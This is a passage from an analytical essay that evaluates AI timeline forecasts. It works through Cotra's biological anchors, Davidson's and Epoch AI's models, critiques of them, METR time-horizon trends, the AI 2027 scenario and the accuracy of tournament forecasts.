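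The early optimists may be over-represented too. Most publications from the first years of AI did not forecast how fast the field would progress, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptical scientists had less reason to write about it than Simon or Minsky did. Some doubters did speak up. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue their case at a 1961 panel and replied that he was "not at all converted". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965, which Muehlhauser judged largely correct when he read it half a century later. Neither gave a date that would count as a forecast in such a collection.

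## Forecasts that multiply spending, chips and algorithms

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train one. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which most people call Bio Anchors, became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

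Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 algorithms. She then projected spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and multiplied the three together. Her forecast date is the year when the product reaches the estimated amount, meaning somebody could afford the training run.

### Six guesses at the compute required

Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. For her lifetime anchor, she assumed that machines learn roughly as efficiently as people. She put the brain's speed at 10¹⁵ operations a second and the time from birth to peak productivity at 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Existing models learned far less efficiently (GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading), so she multiplied the result by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat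 arbitrary.

The evolution anchor assumes that researchers would have to repeat the work of natural selection. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems like those of nematodes, tiny worms that perform perhaps 10,000 operations a second each. The total is 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations.

She gave the most weight to three anchors based on neural networks, which use the formula

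training compute = F × H × n

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because artificial designs may be less efficient. A scaling law relates the number of training examples, n, to the number of parameters. H, the horizon, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to get one useful piece of feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a company might wait months.

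Cotra's median requirement was 3 × 10³⁴ operations with a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. That implies about 10¹⁴ examples, since 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴.

The genome anchor also uses long horizons but assumes far fewer parameters, about as many as there are bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution selected good genomes, which are much smaller than the brains they produce. Cotra was sceptical because, if the anchor were right, a model that could learn new video games as well as a person might have cost only about $2 million to train, yet nobody had trained one.

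| Anchor | Main assumption | Median compute with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn about a thousandth as efficiently as people | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ |
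| Evolution | Researchers must match all of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime median is 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁷ because Cotra lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if those amounts were enough, some company would probably have built the system already. According to Epoch AI's summary, she spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

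The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her illustrations, a fraction q of the training examples teaches the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder teaches skills ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and the training run then needs about 150,000 times as much compute.

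### From an amount of compute to a date

A calculation with round numbers close to Cotra's shows how the second half works. Suppose that in 2025 the largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the run performs 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms have improved by 1.3x a year since 2020, the run is equivalent to one of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor requires 20 million times as many.

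Suppose also that spending doubles every two years (1.41x a year), the price of computation halves every two and a half years (1.32x), and algorithms keep improving by 1.3x. Effective compute then grows by 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3 = 2.42x a year, and

years needed = log(20,000,000) / log(2.42) = 19

The training run becomes affordable in 2044, at a price of about $720 billion.

Cotra did this for every anchor, with a range of values for the compute required, and combined the results. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives her probability of transformative AI as over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the median as 2053. By 2022, Cotra had revised her median to 2040.

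Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, points out that the method treats computing power as the bottleneck. It assumes that transformative AI would probably follow once someone could pay for the computation. But developers would also have to find the training examples. In the medium-horizon case, 10¹⁴ examples of nine hours each come to about 100 billion years of experience. Cotra's calculation includes the cost of processing these examples but not the cost of obtaining them.

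### What Davidson added

In Bio Anchors, algorithms improve at a fixed rate, however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson dropped this assumption in a 2023 model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. He split AI research into many tasks, covering both software and hardware, and assumed that AI would take over more of them as effective compute grew. Automating tasks adds to the research effort, which improves algorithms and chips, and those improvements let AI take over more tasks.

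Davidson used a compute requirement in line with Cotra's. He assumed that, with 2022 algorithms, AI able to do 20% of human cognitive work would take 10³² operations and AI able to do all of it would take 10³⁶, or 10,000 times as many. If effective compute grew by 2.5x a year, that increase would take ten years. In Davidson's model it takes about three and a half, because AI helps with the research and because investors spend much more once AI can do 6% of the work in the economy.

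With Davidson's preferred inputs, his model forecasts that AI will be able to do everything by about 2040. Alexander gives the model's median as 2043, ten years earlier than his figure for Bio Anchors. The two dates are compatible because a single run with best-guess inputs doesn't have to match the median of many runs.

The feedback loop made the forecast depend on something else that nobody had measured, namely how much work AI can do at each level of compute. Davidson's code derives the whole curve from two inputs: R, the compute required for full automation, and G, the gap between 20% and 100%. The requirement for 5% automation, for example, is

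R / G^(9.5/7)

With R = 10³⁶ and G = 10⁴, the 5% requirement is about 4 × 10³⁰ operations. Suppose the hardest tasks take 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, while the 20% level stays the same. R rises to 10³⁹ and G to 10⁷, but the 5% requirement falls to about 3 × 10²⁹. The first tasks then need about twelve times less compute, and the investment boom arrives roughly two and a half years earlier. This result comes only from the shape of the curve, and there is no reason to expect it in reality.

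### Replacing the brain with a scaling law

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses a scaling law instead of biology to estimate how much compute a model would need to write scientific papers that experts can't distinguish from those of human scientists. It assumes that such a model could probably do much of the scientists' work.

In the law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the excess over the unavoidable loss, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal observer that a machine wrote the text. When the excess is smaller, the observer has to read more text to tell. Epoch AI's researchers guessed that a transformative model would have to fool a human judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, and that a human needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal observer.

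The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 21,000 tokens, and an ideal observer would need about 400. Being 90% sure takes odds of nine to one, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence, so each token can supply at most 2.2/400 = 0.0055 units. With Epoch AI's central values for the constants, reducing the excess loss to 0.0055 takes at least about 10³⁴ operations, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

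Epoch AI treats such a figure as a soft upper bound, because researchers may find a cheaper method than imitating human writing. It therefore moves every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale, which turns 10³⁴ into about 3 × 10³¹. After adding projections for spending, chips and algorithms, it forecasts a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a probability of 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

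The method replaces most of the biological guesswork with other guesses. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get the two numbers about human judges. The scaling law describes internet text, not scientific papers. The estimate of 10³⁴ operations is nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run at the time. A convincing paper can also report a false result. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as its researchers' overall view of when transformative AI would arrive.

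Still, the Direct Approach had much better information about one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. It started from an estimate that computer vision algorithms improved by about 2.5x a year, almost twice the rate in Bio Anchors.

### How the growth rates turned out

In 2025 John Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer estimates of each input. Alexander used that work to score Cotra's forecast as well, and concluded that both forecasters had been close on spending and price-performance but far too low on algorithms. The last column of the table shows how much each error would have compounded after five years.

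| Component | Forecast growth per year | Later estimate | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.9x (Davidson) | 2.5–2.6x | 4–5x |
| Price-performance | 1.32x (Cotra) | 1.35–1.49x | 1.1–1.8x |
| Length of the run | Left out | Up to 1.3x | Up to 4x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x (both) | 3x | 65x |
| Effective compute | 2.5–3.6x | 10.7–12x | 230–2,500x |

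Davidson's original settings underestimated spending, though the error was smaller than the one for algorithms. They had world output growing by 1.03x a year, the share of it spent on computing by 1.19x, and the share of computing used for training by 1.55x. Multiplied together, these give growth of 1.9x a year. After five years, that puts spending at a quarter or less of what companies actually spent.

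Crox says Davidson's model assumed growth of about 2.5x a year, while Alexander says both forecasters expected 3.6x. Davidson's 1.9x for spending times 1.3x for algorithms is 2.5x, so Crox's figure seems to leave out improvements in chips, which were very slow in the original settings. Including chip improvements of 1.4x to 1.5x a year raises the total to between 3.5x and 3.7x, which probably explains the difference. However, Alexander also uses 3.6x for the actual growth of physical compute, so he may have repeated that number by mistake.

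The figures for actual growth differ because Crox uses 4x to 5x for training compute and Alexander uses 3.6x. Both use 3x for algorithms. Epoch AI's estimates of growth in spending (2.6x) and price-performance (1.35x) multiply to 3.5x, but its direct measurement of training compute gave 4.6x. Longer training runs or trends measured over different periods could explain the gap.

Cotra based her low figure for algorithms mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which implies about 1.7x a year. She lowered that rate because researchers had been optimising directly for an easy benchmark, which nobody could do for a transformative system. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of the model, and she expected many readers to want to change her assumptions.

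Anson Ho, whose paper is the source of the 3x estimate, accepts that it is weak. Cotra's estimate was very probably too low, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

### How one growth rate moves the date

If algorithms improve 3x a year from 2020 in the simplified calculation, the 2025 training run is equivalent to almost 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms, and effective compute grows by 5.6x a year instead of 2.42x. The medium-horizon run becomes affordable in 2032 instead of 2044, at a cost of $13 billion instead of $720 billion. With Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x, the date would be 2038, so about half of the twelve-year difference comes from Cotra's decision to lower their figure.

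The table repeats this for all six anchors, with spending capped at $1 trillion for a single run.

| Anchor | Algorithms at 1.3x a year | Algorithms at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | Before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2071 | 2041 |

Faster growth also brings the anchors' dates closer together. The evolution anchor requires ten billion times as much compute as the short-horizon one, which puts its date 36 years later in the left column and 13 years later in the right.

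Cotra's model gives a lower chance of transformative AI by a given date when its inputs assume slower progress. With the inputs that superforecasters chose in a forecasting tournament, the chance by 2070 is only about 35%, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values, not ranges, for how fast algorithms improve and compute prices fall. A range from 1.3x to 3x would have put some probability on dates around 2030 even for the medium-horizon anchor. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also expected faster algorithmic progress. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he considered 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI.

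### Do better inputs rescue the model?

Alexander argues that correcting two of Cotra's numbers, the growth rates of compute and algorithms, would have given her a forecast that still looked good six years later. As evidence, he cites Crox's result that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when run with Epoch AI's numbers.

Crox changed the growth rates, but he also cut the compute required for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

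| Version of Davidson's model | AI can do all the work in the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is an average that also allows for slower scenarios. The corrected growth rates account for only about half of the shift. The other half comes from Crox's estimate that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He considered anything from 1% to 10% possible and acknowledged that the estimate was hard to support with data. To project further automation from that starting point, he used Davidson's assumptions about how much more compute each level would take. His version no longer relies on a comparison with the brain, so its success would be little evidence of whether biological comparisons work.

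Alexander also notes that 2030 matches current expectations. That is weak support, because the people who now expect AI to match humans around 2030 have seen the same rapid growth that Crox put into the model. A date near 2030 is also easy to get. If algorithms improve 3x a year, three of Cotra's six anchors give dates between 2028 and 2032, although their compute requirements differ by a factor of 3,000.

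The compute requirements can't be tested directly until there is a transformative system to compare them with. Individual anchors can still fail if training runs pass them and nothing transformative appears. The largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but whether that is enough to test the lifetime anchor depends on how fast algorithms have improved, which is the input Cotra got wrong. If they have improved by 3x a year since 2020, those runs are equivalent to at least 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2020 terms, well past the anchor's median. If they have improved by 1.3x a year, the runs are equivalent to only about 5 × 10²⁶, which is too few to test the anchor fairly.

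Alexander also tries to judge the horizons. He considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because current systems have mastered tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours. This confuses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a finished model can do, with Cotra's, which is the amount of experience needed for one piece of feedback during training. Karnofsky had explained the distinction using the example of writing an essay. A model that has only learned to write a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step.

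Developers train today's models largely to predict the next token, which is about the shortest possible horizon, yet the models can complete tasks that take hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor. But reinforcement learning on longer tasks has also contributed, so it remains unclear how much long-horizon training a transformative system would need.

Crox's scenarios are easier to check. In the central one, AI can do 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. In Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. That is close to Crox's forecast, but Anthropic counted work that Claude led under supervision, whereas Crox meant tasks that a company could profitably hand over to AI. His aggressive scenario, full automation by the end of 2026, is far off track, since none of the work in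 Anthropic's index was fully autonomous.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method as soon as he reviewed it. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the debate, treats two of Yudkowsky's arguments as the most persuasive. One is that the amount of computation the brain does is no help in estimating how much a machine will need. The other is that AI advances through unpredictable changes of method, which a steady growth rate for algorithms can't represent.

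Yudkowsky supported the second argument by applying the model to the past. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers should have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with the old methods and 50 times the compute, which he found absurd.

Later experiments partly support him. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so a single multiplier for every scale would have missed most of it. But their estimate of about 350x at 2023 budgets is still finite, so an old method may still be able to achieve the same result as a new one with enough compute.

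Karnofsky defended Cotra on different grounds. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but argues that it is still useful. In his view, Cotra estimated when brute-force training would become affordable. If researchers find a better approach, transformative AI arrives sooner, and the estimate was still a valid upper limit.

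Treating Cotra's forecast as an upper limit justifies its late dates but not the low probability it gave to early ones, because an upper limit doesn't indicate how much sooner transformative AI might arrive. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by the date that is now the median forecast.

Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive well before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find another method in the meantime. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically sound, although the new method hasn't appeared and deep learning has done better than Yudkowsky's criticism might suggest. Yudkowsky's preference for earlier dates has held up better than Cotra's median so far. But he offered no calculation that others could check part by part, so it is hard to tell how much of his success came from insight.

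### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any computing requirement becomes affordable, even one based on all of animal evolution.

Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's was still useful because it worked out the date implied by Moore's law continuing. The comparison is unfair to Nostalgebraist, because a meteor strike is far less likely than the end of Moore's law within a few decades. In the simplified model, if chips stop getting cheaper in 2025, the medium-horizon date moves from 2044 to 2063. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the same change moves the date only from 2032 to 2034.

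Nostalgebraist was right that the model, as Cotra set it up, depended on chip prices, but this dependence mattered much less than he expected. His passing remark that her forecast for algorithms rested on very little evidence proved to be the more important criticism.

### The dispute over Alexander's defence

Alexander's 2026 review restarted the argument. He argues that progress since 2020 has been smooth and measurable, much as Cotra assumed, and that no new paradigm has emerged. He accepts that reasoning models visibly bent the trend in 2024, but thinks the bend is too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude in the forecasting model.

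Critics answered that reasoning models were the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT models had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the previous one. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4 but was far more capable, partly because it could use extra computation on each answer. Others replied that the gain from longer reasoning is limited, because on hard problems it can soon cost more than paying a person. They added that reinforcement learning uses compute much less efficiently than pre-training.

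Part of this dispute is about how to classify reasoning. A forecaster can count it as a jump in algorithmic efficiency and keep the framework with a higher growth rate. But if forecasters can attribute every surprise to algorithmic efficiency afterwards, no surprise can count as evidence against the framework. The term is useful for forecasting only if someone can estimate it in advance. Cotra's estimate was wrong before reasoning models existed, so they can't be the main explanation for her error.

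The critics also objected to the averaging. Rough estimates often work well because independent errors partly cancel. If five factors are each off by about 2x in random directions, their product is typically off by less than 5x. But this works only if each guess is roughly right. Cotra's anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, and the critics saw the nematodes as a sign that the procedure no longer addressed the question.

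Alexander answers that the extreme anchors balance each other, so removing them and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The critics argue that if a method produces absurd estimates at both ends, the fact that these cancel gives no reason to trust the one in the middle.

The critics have the better argument about the compute requirement, which is still a guess, but their case against splitting the forecast into components is weaker. Because Cotra published each growth rate separately, other people could find the inaccurate one, see how little evidence she had for it, and calculate how much it shifted the forecast date.

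## Forecasts from trend lines and expert panels

Some forecasters extend a line through past results, or ask a group of people what they expect and report the median answer, instead of estimating growth rates for chips, money and algorithms. Both methods can produce numerical predictions for specific dates that anyone can check later.

### METR's line

METR's time horizon is probably the trend that AI forecasters extend most often. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

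P = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

P is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and σ is again the logistic function. Fitting the curve gives h, the model's 50% horizon, and β, which determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, the model completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

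METR then plots the logarithm of h against release dates and draws a straight line through the best models. In 2025 the line gave a doubling time of about seven months, but progress has been faster since. The journalist Lee (2026) lists METR's values for several models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
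|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

A forecaster who started from o1 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have expected a 12-hour horizon in May 2027, 15 months later than it arrived.

The last row is much less certain than it looks, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's value is exactly right, the doubling time since GPT-5 could be anything from six weeks to eight months, so the last step alone doesn't show that progress sped up again. The forecast from o1 still fails, because it gives 2.7 hours for February 2026, well below the interval.

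The uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left few that could show its limit. Above 16 hours, horizons of 20 and 100 hours would produce nearly the same results, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change the estimate a lot.

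The scale also has a problem with short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

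This makes the recent speed-up more impressive. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easy range, yet it took 21 months. The 18-fold increase from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 was entirely outside that range and took 14 months. A forecaster who extends one straight line through all four models treats both increases as the same kind of progress.

### Longer tasks and real work

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For instance, when METR asked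 them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers automatically. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. Even if a trend measured on checkable tasks continues, it may not help us predict when AI will do the rest of a researcher's job.

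Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He relies mainly on data from inside OpenAI and Google, and says the gap between the extrapolations and actual performance is growing. OpenAI reported in November that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

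METR's formula can be fitted to these four numbers, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

Naam is right about the level, since a 50% horizon of about two hours in October is far below the 16 hours or more that METR listed for Claude Mythos Preview in May. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks hardly grew at 80% success, the measure Naam uses for his claim about growth, but at 50% success it doubled in five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trend.

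These numbers are rough because all of the horizons are shorter than most of the tasks OpenAI reported on. The type of work also matters, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If agents fail at some kinds of short task, their 80% horizon can stay low even as they get better at long ones.

### Grading AI 2027

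A scenario can predict a change in the trend. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might speed up its own development. In the scenario, a model matches the best human programmers by March 2027.

The group's forecasts combine evidence from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The trend in time horizons can be extended to the length of task at which a model could replace a programmer. Coding uplift, meaning how much faster people develop software with AI than without it, indicates how much AI is already accelerating research. Revenue is evidence from outside the laboratories of whether customers find the models useful. The forecasts both extrapolate trends and model causes, because the uplift feeds back into later progress.

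Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. The horizon is hard to measure at the high end, and revenue also depends on prices. Estimates of coding uplift usually rest on people's impressions, though surveys can avoid asking people directly how much faster they work. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate still rests on opinion, but the researchers had to weigh agents against something they value.

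The three measures have different units, so comparing them with the scenario requires a common scale. One such scale is how far reality moved along the scenario's timeline. The group estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so twelve months of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 would become 35 months, and the human-level programmer would arrive in March 2028. The group later revised the 65% upward.

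By late 2026, readers of the same scenario disagreed about whether it was too fast or too slow. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), considers the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam considers AI's performance on real research tasks far behind it. They could both be right, since AI can speed up the development of better models while still failing at most long tasks that people give it. Separate grades for each measure are therefore more useful than a single grade for the whole scenario.

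For 2025 at least, the truth lay between METR's old line, which was too slow, and *AI 2027*, which was too fast.

### One panel, two kinds of question

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best test of whether people forecast causes better than outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks to humanity. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could revise them. The questions covered AI benchmarks and three inputs: the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run, and algorithmic efficiency.

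The Forecasting Research Institute published its own accuracy report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, after 38 of the 172 questions had been settled. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities participants had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
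| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their underestimate of AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

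The accuracy summary has no scores for the questions about AI inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the forecasts for those questions and compares them with Cotra's assumptions. Readers can also compare the forecasts with later estimates from Epoch AI.

| Input | Superforecasters' median (90% range) | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar by the end of 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ already in 2023 |
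| Most expensive training run by the end of 2024 | $35 million ($10–70 million) | $60 million already in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in the efficiency of image classifiers, 2024–2030 | 1.5x (1.2–1.6x) | 2.5x in past data |

The $60 million figure is for 2023, so it is a lower limit for the end of 2024. If spending grew about 2.5x in 2024, as later estimates suggest, the largest run cost around $150 million, more than four times the median forecast.

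One table contains probabilities and the other contains quantities, so comparing them takes some care. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a value above it. On these estimates, all three inputs ended up above their ranges, so the superforecasters had in effect given each result less than a 5% chance, compared with 7% to 20% for the three benchmark scores. By this measure, the input forecasts were further off than the benchmark forecasts, except for the one about the mathematics olympiad.

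The spending forecast is the clearest error. The hardware error arises partly because the question asked for the retail price of a widely used processor, whereas large companies pay less and gain from AI-specific improvements such as lower-precision arithmetic. The efficiency question can hardly be scored as asked, because it relied on a public table of image-classification results that OpenAI had set up, and participants noticed that nobody was submitting anything to it. Epoch AI's 2.5x comes from an analysis published two months after the tournament closed, so it is a better measure of the trend participants should have known about than of what happened afterwards.

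### Why the input forecasts were so low

Part of the problem was that participants didn't know the current values. Some used old hardware data and unknowingly predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the 2022 price. Training costs were harder to look up than hardware prices or the best published benchmark scores. Participants wrote that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years. But in 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $50 million, and didn't release it until March 2023. So the median forecast for the end of 2024 was probably out of date before the tournament ended, and participants had no way to know.

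They also expected growth to slow. Rose Hadshar collected their reasons in an analysis with the institute. Technology companies were cutting costs, and the "days of 'easy money'" might be over. DeepMind's Chinchilla results had shown that models were too large for their training data, which suggested to some participants that developers would train smaller models. Others thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the need to spend.

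These were sensible observations about 2022. But companies responded to cheaper computing by buying much more of it, and they could use the extra computing for more data as well as larger models. The superforecasters' range for long-run spending growth was only 6% to 11% a year, compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. These are company totals, not the cost of one run, but they make a rate of 11% look very unlikely.

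Multiplying the forecasts makes the result worse. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, the price of computing halves every 4.1 years, and the compute needed for a given result halves every 1.6 years. Effective compute then grows by

1.09 × 1.18 × 1.54 = 2x a year

Recent estimates put it at more than 10x a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the first two rates are averages up to 2050, and growth will probably slow before then. Still, the errors all go in the same direction, so they compound.

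The participants evidently didn't derive their benchmark forecasts from their input forecasts. If they had, they would probably have expected even slower progress on the benchmarks. Splitting the question would have made this panel's forecasts less accurate, because its members knew less about each input than about benchmark progress.

The experts did better on spending, although their median of $60 million for 2024 was also too low. Their range for long-run growth reached 19.5% a year. Their efficiency range was only slightly higher than the superforecasters'. For algorithms, both groups came closer to recent estimates than Cotra had two years earlier, mostly because they extended Hernandez and Brown's trend, while she had lowered it.

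### People compared with simple rules

The institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, didn't beat either algorithm. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

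This result covers all 38 settled questions, including those on nuclear weapons and carbon capture. Many of them concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple rules tend to predict well. The result therefore doesn't show that extending a straight trend line beats expert forecasts on AI in particular.

In an earlier contest limited to nearer-term questions, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his findings. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and the true results on the MATH benchmark were far into the upper tail of their forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had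 improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

A good general forecasting record hasn't reliably led to accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks, whereas knowledge of the field has helped somewhat. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. That works well for wars and elections but gives estimates that are too low for a quantity that grows exponentially.

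How accurate forecasters look also depends on how far ahead they forecast. Participants in Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) could update their forecasts until the question closed in January 2025, when the leading scores were already public. The final community median was 95.05% and the result was 94.8%, but this is little evidence that the crowd had foreseen the result in 2021.

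The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts about AI repeatedly, so it can see whether they learn from their errors. One of its 2026 questions was what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. By May, models had nearly reached the panel's forecast. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would end the year at more than three times its May value.

This question is a better test than one about the 50% horizon. A model's 80% horizon is several times shorter, so METR still has tasks both shorter and longer than it. The question won't be settled until the end of December, but the panel is already unlikely to have overestimated. It had seen four more years of rapid progress than the tournament's participants, and still seems to have expected too little.

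### When a driver changes

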